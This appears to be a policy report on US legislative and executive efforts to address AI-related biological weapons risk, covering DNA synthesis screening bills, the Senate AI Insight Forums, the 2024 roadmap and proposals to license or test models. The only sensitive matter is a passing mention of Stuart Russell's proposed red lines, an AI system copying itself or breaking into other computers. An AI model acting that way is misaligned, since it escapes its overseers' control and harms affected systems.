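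A much shorter bill, the *American Relief Act, 2025*, followed on December 19. It replaced the whole pandemic title with a single section called "National health security extensions." That bill also failed, but a similar one passed, and Biden signed it on December 21. The law funded the government and extended several expiring health programs for a short time, according to AAMC's *Continuing Resolution Extends Government Funding and Health Provisions*.

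S. 2333 and both House renewal bills expired when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Section 407 expired with them, almost 18 months after HELP had approved it.

### Another attempt in 2025

Senators Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan Health Care Act* (2025) on March 6, 2025, eight days before the stopgap funding was due to run out. The bill, S. 891, seems to revive the December health package. Like the package's health division, it begins with Medicaid enrollment, and one of its short titles is the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act, according to LegiScan's *US SB891* (2025).

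If Wyden and Sanders kept the December text on pandemics, S. 891 had no separate section on AI. The bill went to the Finance Committee, which handles Medicare and Medicaid, and LegiScan records no further action. Despite its name, the bill had no Republican sponsor, so it had little chance of advancing in a Senate that Republicans by then controlled.

Budd and Markey had reintroduced their strategy bill the month before, as S. 501. No senator seems to have pushed for the National Academies study in the same way. Sanders had supported it as part of a much larger bill, and Casey and Romney, two of that bill's other original sponsors, had left the Senate in January.

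### The renewal effort of 2026

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican and a physician, took over the House effort in 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They began by asking health groups and other organizations what a new law should contain. Some of the answers drew on the 2023 Senate bill. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) asked them to revive the bill's provisions on testing wastewater for diseases and on regional laboratories. The society also wanted Congress to review federal powers over biosecurity for gaps, but its letter did not mention AI.

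Dunn and Trahan introduced their bill on November 24, 2026. They kept the initials PAHPA but changed the name to the Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026). The announcement said the bill would help the country prepare for natural disasters, CBRN threats and emerging dangers to health.

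In their statements on renewing the law, Trahan mentioned measles and flu, and Dunn mentioned Ebola, a suspected plague incident in Russia and Iran's nuclear ambitions. Neither mentioned AI. The bill could still contain a provision on AI, since a sponsor might easily leave a short study out of a press release.

The two members introduced the bill 40 days before the 119th Congress was due to end on January 3, 2027. To pass by then, it would probably need to be added to a larger bill. If it did not pass, they would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. If Congress added the text of section 407 and the President signed the bill on January 3, HHS would have until mid-February 2027 to seek a contract. The Academies' report could then arrive as late as February 2029. The HHS report could arrive as late as February 2030, more than three years after the period in Amodei's warning ended.

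## Bills to screen orders for synthetic DNA

A person who gets information from an AI system still has to make the biological weapon. Someone who cannot obtain a dangerous organism may need to order genetic material, and the companies that sell it can screen the order. In her December 2025 testimony, Pannu called this part of the supply chain "the digital-to-physical barrier".

In 2023 and 2024, members of Congress proposed updating the government's advice on screening, developing technical standards for it, and requiring it. None of the proposals became law. As of early December 2026, federal law does not require every supplier to screen, although a new White House policy will require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that do.

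### What a supplier checks

Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. If the software flags an order, the supplier can ask for more information, refuse the sale or report the order. Federal guidance also recommends keeping records of transfers of sequences of concern, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*.

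Neither checking the sequence nor checking the customer is enough by itself. Vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous pathogens, so a flagged sequence seldom proves bad intent. Checking only customers would mean investigating thousands of people who want harmless material.

Screening protects only against orders placed with suppliers that screen. Pannu told the House that more than 30 leading suppliers, most of them American, have promised to do so, but nobody can compel the others. Benchtop synthesizers make genetic material in the buyer's own laboratory, so the check has to take place when the company sells the machine or inside the machine itself. NIST has warned that screening may also miss new sequences designed by AI.

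Synthetic DNA is also not the only starting point for a dangerous organism. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University made this point to the journal Science, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) in China Science Daily. She considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

### An older idea

Concern about gene synthesis predates ChatGPT by about two decades. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), scientists made a virus chemically in 2002, and private organizations began working on ways to prevent misuse. By the mid-2000s, these organizations had developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily. HHS finalized voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010.

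On July 18, 2023, Senators John Hickenlooper and Ted Budd introduced a bill to update the HHS guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which was out of date. A summary of the bill, *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2023), said that HHS had not revised the guidance since 2010 and that the government had no central database of sequences of concern. The summary did not mention AI, although Budd was promoting two bills on AI and biology that week.

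### From advice to a mandate

LegiScan's *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* shows that the Hickenlooper–Budd bill, S. 2356, never advanced beyond the Senate HELP Committee. But the committee approved very similar provisions as section 405 of S. 2333, the pandemic preparedness bill, which Congress never enacted.

Section 405 would have given HHS one year to update its guidance. Under the Senate text, the new version had to include recommendations on checking sequences and customers, choosing software, building safeguards into equipment and keeping records. HHS would also have maintained a list of sequences of concern, taken suggestions for it from the public, surveyed the industry and given technical advice to companies that asked.

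Suppliers could have ignored all of these recommendations, because the section contained no penalties and gave HHS no power to enforce them. The only use section 405 mentioned for the industry survey was updating the guidance, although Hickenlooper's office had said that such reviews would inform future regulation. HHS could revise its guidance without a new law, and later did. The revised guidance covers makers of benchtop machines as well as DNA suppliers.

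Members introduced the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, H.R. 9194, in the House on July 30, 2024, and the Science Committee approved it by voice vote on September 11, according to The Lobby's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*. Under the bill, NIST would have developed standards and best practices for screening, which suppliers would also have been free to disregard. Still, a regulator cannot sensibly require accurate screening until someone has worked out how to measure accuracy, so the bill could have helped prepare for a mandate.

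Of the three bills, only the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, proposed by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo, would have made screening mandatory. It would have directed HHS to issue a regulation requiring suppliers and equipment makers to screen for misuse, and then to verify that they did. Federal agencies and recipients of federal money could have bought only from verified companies. The bill covered any company that made genetic material for delivery to a customer in the United States, including foreign suppliers.

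The bill set no deadline for the regulation and would have let HHS exempt whole classes of supplier. It would have required HHS to seek rules whose benefits exceeded their costs, and to report to Congress by January 1, 2026 on how federal research agencies were complying.

The penalty clause also seems to contain a drafting error. It would have let the government revoke or withhold federal research funding from violators, but it refers to the paragraph on fees. The sponsors probably meant the next paragraph, which restricts where recipients of federal money can buy synthetic DNA. HHS might still have had other ways to punish a supplier, because the bill placed its requirements in the law on especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, which already has enforceable penalties.

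Senator Markey's version, S. 2400, went to the Senate HELP Committee on July 19, 2023. Representative Eshoo's version, H.R. 4702, went to the House health subcommittee two days later. Neither bill went any further. The table lists the proposals from weakest to strongest.

| Proposal | Who would act | Must every supplier screen? | AI in the text? | Furthest step by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
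| H.R. 9194 | NIST | No | Yes | House committee approval |
| Section 405 of S. 2333 | HHS | No | No | Senate committee approval |
| S. 2400 and H.R. 4702 | HHS | Yes, unless HHS exempted it | No | Referral to committee |

I put H.R. 9194 below section 405 because HHS guidance would at least have told suppliers what the government wanted them to do.

### How much of this was about AI

Neither section 405 nor the Securing Gene Synthesis Act mentions AI. Markey's bill on assessing AI risks and his screening bill have consecutive numbers, S. 2399 and S. 2400, so he may have seen them as a pair, but the argument for screening did not depend on AI.

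AI gave members of Congress a new reason to take up a proposal that biosecurity experts already had. By 2024, H.R. 9194 explicitly included risks from AI in its call for best practices on managing risks in biological research, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024). The House Science Committee later cited advances in AI and synthetic biology as a reason for the bill's successor in its own *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*.

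### The case for a mandate

Voluntary screening leaves gaps, and an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that supports a mandate, reports that in recent tests several American companies asked the buyer nothing before shipping material they should have questioned. It quotes Emily Leproust, chief executive of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, as saying that most companies behave well but "there are some companies that are not good actors".

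Competition makes the problem worse because a supplier that screens has to pay for software and staff, and may lose impatient customers to a rival that doesn't screen. Requiring every supplier to screen would remove that rival's advantage.

In June 2026 scientists, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record keeping mandatory, as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reported. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, whose staff helped organize the letter.

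The AI executives endorsed a rule for another industry. The Congressional Research Service noted that the letter proposed duties for DNA companies but none for developers of AI models or biological design tools. The DNA manufacturers' support is stronger evidence that companies can bear the burden of screening, though those that already screen would also benefit if their competitors had to pay for it.

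### The case against

Opponents can point first to cost. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) expect the cost to be modest. They cite an analysis focused on Britain that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and expect a broadly similar result in the United States. Any such estimate depends heavily on the assumed chance of an attack, which nobody knows well. Two of the three authors also work for Americans for Responsible Innovation. But many leading suppliers already screen voluntarily, which suggests the cost is not ruinous.

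A more practical objection is that screening would also flag harmless orders. Suppose suppliers receive 100,000 orders, ten of them malicious, and their software flags nine of the ten along with 1 percent of the harmless orders. They would have to review about 1,009 orders to find the nine malicious ones. Checking the customers should clear most of the harmless orders, but it takes time, and a new company or small laboratory would probably wait longer than a well-known university.

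Some business might also move abroad. Tom Inglesby had told senators that most of the market was already there. A rule based on where the customer lives reduces this risk, because a supplier that moved would still have to follow the rule to sell to Americans. It does much less to cover sales to foreign buyers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that suppliers elsewhere might adopt American standards to keep access to the American market, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

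Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large suppliers could favor requirements that small ones cannot afford. Hovde and colleagues think uniform standards would make this less likely.

These objections are mostly reasons to write a mandate carefully, with accurate software and quick reviews, and are weaker reasons to let some suppliers skip screening.

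### Screening as a condition of federal money

The White House made more progress than Congress by attaching conditions to research grants. Following President Biden's executive order on AI, the White House science office published a framework on April 29, 2024. Recipients of federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic genetic material, and benchtop machines for making it, only from companies that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

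On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Pannu told the House that the order also called for a legislative proposal to cover buyers without federal funding. The replacement appeared on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. Until then, suppliers did not know what the government would require.

The new policy is considerably stricter than the 2024 framework, under which suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must now use screening systems that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers and screening systems by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

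New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified system has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. 王 reported that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder and hoped it would lead suppliers to screen all their customers. He also expected it to create much more work for biosafety officers at research institutions. Gronvall pointed out that the policy exempts machines already in use and only encourages manufacturers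 to buy them back or offer trade-ins.

The policy still does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with no federally funded customers have little reason to. A later administration could also weaken the policy without congressional approval.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

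Representatives Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, revived the NIST bill in April 2025 as H.R. 3029. The House passed it in July 2026. In *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*, the House Science Committee listed among the bill's highlights that it would strengthen biosecurity "without new federal mandates".

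The version of the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* that went to the House floor (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have NIST test screening methods and convene a group of companies, universities, nonprofits and customers to agree on best practices. NIST would report to Congress within 18 months of the group's first meeting, but the bill sets no date for that meeting. It authorizes $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031, out of money already authorized for NIST's laboratories. NIST was already working on screening standards, so the bill would mainly give that work a firmer legal basis. The bill still needs the Senate's approval.

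On January 29, 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar revived the proposal for mandatory screening by introducing S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would put the Department of Commerce in charge of the rules, whereas Markey and Eshoo had chosen HHS. Suppliers would undergo audits, and violators could face civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies and other organizations, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. These fines would apply even to suppliers that receive no federal money and so have no federal grants to lose.

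Cotton said the country had to keep its biotechnology away from people who would misuse it, without letting "outdated federal policies" hold it back (Idaho Business Review, *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation linked the bill to AI more directly, endorsing it as a response to concern that AI makes dangerous sequences easier to design and acquire (Rocco, *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*).

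S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, members of both parties introduced another gene synthesis security bill, H.R. 10197, in the House on August 31, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither bill has become law, and both will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress acts first.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. It proposes that Commerce issue binding rules within a year of enactment for every supplier, whether or not its customers receive federal money, and that NIST test screening systems against AI-designed sequences. Even strong supporters of screening do not expect it to catch everything. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets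 a goal for 2030 of having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

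## The closed Senate forums and the 2024 roadmap

While the bills on AI risk and DNA screening waited in committee, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, held nine closed meetings with outside experts in the autumn of 2023. He ran them with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. On May 15, 2024, the four senators published a policy roadmap. They agreed that AI could make biological weapons more dangerous, but they mostly asked others to consider how to respond.

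### How the forums worked

The senators began with three briefings for their colleagues in the summer of 2023, the last one classified. The nine AI Insight Forums then ran from September 13 to December 6. The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, said more than 150 experts took part, including company heads, investors, academics, union officials and civil rights leaders. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Sam Altman attended the first forum.

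Every senator could attend, but the four organizers moderated. In *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young*, an interview with Martin Casado (2024), Young said that members were "invited to witness these guided conversations" and take notes. Under Schumer's plan for the eighth forum, he and Young would lead an hour on risks, and then Rounds and Heinrich would lead a discussion of solutions. The plan gave no role to other senators, such as Edward Markey and Ted Budd.

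Young said that several committees would normally have held public hearings of two or three hours each, which often leave members with a shallow understanding. He thought people had been more candid without cameras. The working group also wanted experts to challenge one another, and noted that AI did not belong to any single committee.

These aims were reasonable, since senators had asked nothing about the evidence for Dario Amodei's forecast at the hearing where he testified. But the eighth forum had 17 participants and lasted two hours, which left about seven minutes each even if no senator spoke. Because the meeting was closed, there is also no public transcript, so outsiders cannot check what someone said or whether anyone objected.

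Young wanted the forums to do more than educate senators. He told Casado that they had helped "keep certain colleagues honest," referring to those who might have been ready to regulate aggressively. He also said the organizers had spent at least half the time on the benefits of AI. He was speaking at an event held by Andreessen Horowitz, Casado's venture capital firm, so he may have stressed what that audience wanted to hear.

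### December 6, 2023: the people who pressed the danger

The last two forums took place on the same day. The eighth, on long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios", began at 10:30 a.m. and the ninth, on national security, at 3:00 p.m., as Schumer announced in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today’s Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*.

Schumer (2023) raised biology at the start, asking in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* whether people could use AI "to more easily create a deadly novel pathogen". He also asked the participants to stop comparing AI itself to biological weapons, because most uses of AI were not nearly as dangerous.

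Rocco Casagrande, executive chair of the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, gave the most detailed warning. Gryphon had tested models for Anthropic and other developers since February. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (Casagrande, 2023), he reported that his staff had written several dozen questions about making a biological weapon and asked the models each one at least ten times, because their answers can vary. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always.

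Casagrande's team also compared the models with versions that simulated their performance several months or a year earlier. The simulated earlier versions did significantly worse on more than a dozen questions, asked 10,000 times. Anthropic had not published the comparison behind Amodei's forecast. Casagrande's statement provided some of the missing detail, though he gave no scores either. He thought models that could truly help an attacker might be available within a year, sooner than Amodei had predicted.

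Casagrande also described the RAND experiment on attack planning, on which his company had worked. He wrote that teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams with only the internet, but that the scientific side showed no significant difference. He called this preliminary because there were so few teams. The senators received his account before RAND's published results, which combined the two sides into one score and showed no benefit from a model. The two accounts may not strictly conflict.

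He acknowledged the main weakness in the evidence, which was that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to show how much language models would help someone misuse biology, or in what way.

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had testified beside Amodei, returned to the subject. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) argued that an AI system able to design a lethal, highly contagious virus would be very dangerous even if it was bad at everything else. He wanted the government to treat powerful systems as unsafe until their developers proved them safe, as it does with new drugs. He also thought a regulator, rather than a company's chief executive, should decide whether to release a powerful model openly.

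Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, listed biosecurity first among newly emerging risks and said that open-source models made all of them dramatically worse. He relied on the same evidence as in July. He proposed that companies prove their systems would not cross certain "red lines". His examples were copying themselves or breaking into other computers, revealing classified information, and defaming real people; they did not include helping to make a biological weapon.

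The two leading AI companies expressed less alarm. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) wrote on behalf of Anthropic that the company was preparing for catastrophic misuse, such as terrorists or states using AI to make biological weapons, but he stated twice that existing systems did not pose an "imminent concern". This is compatible with Amodei's position, since Amodei had also said that the models of 2023 were unreliable. But Kaplan did not repeat Amodei's estimate of two to three years, so a senator who read only Kaplan's statement would not have learned how soon Anthropic expected serious biological risks.

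OpenAI's Aleksander Mądry led a new team that studied catastrophic risks. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023) listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as one of the team's four priorities, along with cyberattacks, personalized persuasion and AI that acts on its own. Mądry wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements but had none to report.

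### The people who called it speculative or a distraction

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, made the fullest case against alarm. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023), he called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" and said they might distract Congress from AI products that were already risky. He pointed out that ChatGPT can give good advice on winning an Olympic medal, but winning one is still very hard. He thought the same was true of building biological weapons, because the laboratory work would remain difficult. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to agree, though he did not say how many he had consulted.

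The 2025 laboratory trial supported Ng on this point, as beginners with AI did no better on the central tasks than beginners without it. His other arguments were weaker. He proposed estimating the risk by assigning a probability to every step that would have to happen and multiplying the probabilities. He used this method to put the chance of human extinction at one in ten million over a century, but he gave no figures for a biological attack. The method can also mislead if a single model helps with every step, because modest gains at each step multiply into a large overall gain.

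Ng also suggested that new cures would serve as an early warning, because drug companies would be producing many of them quickly and cheaply before terrorists could design dangerous organisms. This might work for entirely new pathogens but would be much less useful for known ones, which nobody has to design. Clinical trials could also delay the warning, because they take so long that cures could appear well after companies are able to make them.

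He asked Congress to fund NIST and the Department of Energy to work out which risks were realistic, with help from health and homeland security officials on biology. But he opposed regulating AI models themselves, and compared doing so to regulating electric motors because someone might use one in a weapons laboratory.

Two other skeptics said little or nothing about biology. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research organization, mentioned new pathogens in her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (Omaar, 2023) only as one way someone might misuse a "God-like" AI far beyond any existing system. She compared such fears to the worry that a particle accelerator would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about "grandiose, uncertain claims". Her warning was fair as applied to superintelligence,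 but it did not address Casagrande's claims about existing models.

In his written statement, Martin Casado (2023) complained that people who predicted the end of humanity offered little or no data. He thought they were drawing attention away from real problems such as cybersecurity and consumer privacy. He did not mention biological weapons, although the forum had more data on them than on any other subject.

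Alexander Titus is hard to place in either camp. He studied AI and the life sciences at the University of Southern California and was a member of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it, but he wrote in a personal capacity. In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus* (Titus, 2023), he said that every test he had seen indicated that language models could put together information useful to an attacker. Each time, he had asked the testers how much of that information was already on the internet, and as far as he knew, nobody had made that comparison.

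Titus therefore wanted Congress to establish baselines before it restricted anything. He described a neglected doomsday scenario in which fear of AI slows drug development and food production, and people die as a result. He supported better screening by DNA suppliers and separate rules for chatbots and biological design tools. He also cited the Markey–Budd legislation as a good opportunity to collect evidence and to seek advice from economists, doctors, ethicists and others outside the usual circle of AI and biosecurity experts.

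Titus and Casagrande disagreed less about the danger than their tone suggests. Both wanted someone to measure uplift properly, but Casagrande thought developers had to act before the results were available, while Titus was more worried about acting on a false alarm.

### What written statements can show about a closed meeting

Participants submitted statements of up to five pages before the event, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). The roadmap's appendix includes statements from 16 of the 17 people at the eighth forum. These are good evidence of what each person wanted senators to read, but not of the discussion, because participants wrote them before hearing any questions or replies.

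The lack of a public transcript matters most where the statements contradict each other. Casado wrote that the AI industry had "solved" the problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions, while Russell called their inner workings "largely impossible to understand". Russell was much closer to the truth, but the public can't check whether he or a senator corrected Casado.

A few details of the conversation became public. Bourgon, whose research institute was concerned about losing control of AI, said he told the group that future general AI systems would differ from earlier technologies. Casado recalled Young asking for his "P doom", his estimate of the probability that humanity suffers a catastrophe. When Casado asked him the same question in March, Young answered "low, but not non-existent", and said the first step was to study such dangers before taking costlier action.

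Schumer told reporters that the panelists had taken a calmer approach than many AI experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed four points on which he thought everyone could agree. They included the need for guardrails and for research on making AI systems follow human intentions, but none concerned biology. The organizers wrote in their official summary that participants "varied substantially" in how much they worried about catastrophe but mostly agreed that more research was needed.

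The public record of the ninth forum contains less on this subject. The forum's 21 participants included the heads of several defense technology companies, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory and Gregory Allen, who had discussed biological weapons with senators that September. The official summary covers competition with China, military investment, cyber operations and drones, but not CBRN threats, though Allen or another participant may have raised them.

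The appendix links to no written statements for the first forum. That was apparently where a researcher made the claim about Meta's AI system and biological weapons that Senator Maggie Hassan later repeated in public. Meta executives Mark Zuckerberg and Nick Clegg attended, but the Senate's published record does not show whether either replied.

### What the roadmap says about biological weapons

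The policy part of the roadmap takes up about 20 pages, and its main passage on AI and biological weapons is a single paragraph near the end, under national security. The four senators wrote that AI "has the potential to increase the risk posed by bioweapons" and that it matters to federal defenses against CBRN threats. They did not say how large the risk was, when it might arrive or what evidence had persuaded them.

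They then encouraged committees to consider recommendations from the biotechnology commission to which Titus and Young belonged and from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had finished its work in 2021. The senators singled out advice on keeping "adversaries" from procuring what they would need for an "AI-enhanced bioweapon program". That wording suggests a hostile government or a well-organized group buying equipment and technology, whereas Amodei and Casagrande had been at least as worried about individuals who ask a chatbot for help.

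The biotechnology commission delivered its final report in April 2025, three months after the 118th Congress ended, so committees in that Congress could not adopt its plan.

Forum participants had suggested several ways to decide which AI systems to regulate, including by the computing power used to train them and by what people use them for. The senators preferred an approach that "focuses on the capabilities of AI systems". This resembles the rule Altman had favored, but the senators did not name any capability that should count as dangerous. Where tests could not yet measure a capability, they suggested a temporary substitute, and computing power is the obvious candidate.

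**Testing.** The senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". Amodei had gone further and wanted the law to forbid such releases. Titus had told the forum that nobody had yet established measures or baselines for AI in the life sciences, so the senators' advice would have had little effect on biological risks at the time. The senators also asked committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". Inglesby had asked Congress to impose such a requirement six months earlier.

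**Export controls.** The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, controls exports of sensitive technology, including advanced chips and some biotechnology. The senators wanted committees to make sure it did so actively, and to study whether it needed new powers over AI. They also asked for a framework to decide "when, or if" the government should restrict exports of powerful AI systems, and another to identify systems so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify them, as it does with information about nuclear weapons design. These proposals suit the danger from foreign states, but they would not stop someone in the United States from misusing a chatbot, and they would come too late for a model whose weights were already online.

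Almost every item depends on someone else choosing to act, as the senators' verbs make clear.

| Wording | Example | What it commits anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Recognizes" | AI is important to biotechnology | Nothing |
| "Encourages" companies | Test systems and hold back those that fail | Nothing; companies may refuse |
| "Encourages" committees to "consider" or "explore" | The two commissions' advice on biological weapons | Nothing; committees may decline even to look |
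| "Encourages" committees to "develop" | Frameworks for testing and export controls | Nothing, though the request is more definite |
| "Supports" | Money to assess and reduce CBRN threats | The four senators' backing; Congress must still pass a spending law |
| "Will collaborate" | Staying informed about what adversaries can do | A promise by the four senators themselves |

"Will collaborate" is the closest the four came to an obligation in this area, and it obliged them only to keep learning.

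### $32 billion for research, and no figure for CBRN

The senators were more specific about money. They called for federal spending on AI innovation outside defense to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. The figure came from the 2021 commission, which had proposed $8 billion for 2024, $16 billion for 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. The commission's chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, attended two of the forums.

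The senators listed work on CBRN threats separately from this sum, among 12 priorities for defense-related emergency funding, for which they gave no amount. One item would fund the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Energy, and other relevant agencies, to assess and reduce CBRN threats that AI had made worse. The senators did not name the Department of Health and Human Services, which Markey and Budd had wanted to put in charge.

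Another item supported federal funding for "further advancements in AI-augmented chemical and biological synthesis" and for safeguards against dangerous materials and pathogens. The two aims can be compatible, because researchers need the technology to develop medicines. The senators did not specify any safeguard, though Titus and several earlier witnesses had recommended DNA screening.

Some of the $32 billion could have helped indirectly. The senators wanted to fund testing facilities at NIST and its new AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

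The imbalance is probably largely due to the four's search for proposals that had consensus. Everyone at the second forum had agreed that the government should spend at least as much on AI research as the 2021 commission recommended, but people at the eighth forum disagreed about whether catastrophic risks deserved much attention at all. A document limited to points of agreement was therefore bound to be precise about research money and vague about biological weapons.

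### Reception, and what became of the proposals

The biotechnology commission praised the roadmap. This is weak evidence of the roadmap's quality, because the senators had just asked committees to consider the commission's advice and one of those senators sat on the commission.

Critics thought the senators had asked too little of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* warned that OpenAI and Google were racing to build riskier systems "without meaningful guardrails or oversight". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had taken part in the second forum.

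The senators replied that they had never meant to write the laws themselves, and that the roadmap was a guide for the committees that would draft them. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected a finished bill, because legislation normally goes through those committees anyway, but it doesn't explain why the guide was so general. The senators set no deadlines, and they published the roadmap less than eight months before the Congress ended, with an election in between.

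The roadmap mentions six pending bills by number, on subjects such as research computing, small business loans and the effects of automation on jobs. It mentions neither of the Markey–Budd bills on AI and biology, although Titus had drawn the forum's attention to them. It also omits the bills on DNA screening.

Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) reported hopes that the forums would lay the groundwork for significant legislation in 2024. On biological threats, the clearest result was the MedShield Act of September 2024, whose sponsors included Rounds. It would have created a federal program to use AI to prepare for and respond to pandemics. The bill reflected the roadmap's interest in AI as a defense, and would have helped against natural outbreaks as well as attacks. It would not have required developers to test their models or DNA suppliers to screen orders. The bill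 expired with the 118th Congress.

Other proposals matched parts of the roadmap but did not come from it. Mitt Romney's group published its framework for licensing AI a month before the roadmap, and the roadmap was not addressed to the House, where members introduced the bill on DNA screening standards. Congress adjourned without passing the emergency AI funding meant to pay for the work on CBRN threats.

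## Proposals to test or license AI models for biological danger

The Senate roadmap left committees to decide when developers should have to test their models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing AI developers in September 2023. In April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed licensing the most powerful future models to guard against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. In December they introduced a bill that replaced the license with a federal review. Congress enacted none of these proposals. As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to test a model for biological danger before releasing it.

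### Four ways to check a model

| Tool | What the developer must do | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, unless it has promised to test | The developer may release the model |
| Mandatory testing | Run required tests or let others run them | The developer may release the model after testing |
| Licensing | Get approval first | The developer must wait |
| Federal review | Notify an office and send it information | The developer may release the model |

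Dario Amodei wanted a law that would require companies to test their models and stop the release of dangerous ones. Congress could also require only the tests and let companies decide what to do about the results, including whether to release a dangerous model.

Under both licensing and review, officials examine a model and may block its release. The two systems differ most when an agency is short of staff. Licensing applications then pile up and delay developers, whereas under a review system models are released without anyone in government having examined them.

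### Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, September 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley published their plan about six weeks after Amodei testified. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), as reproduced in AGORA, called for an independent oversight body to license companies that developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release, handling data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general.

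The plan covered models already on the market, unlike most of that July's White House commitments. But the license would have depended on the company's programs. The framework did not say that the overseer would approve each model, or what would happen if a model failed a test.

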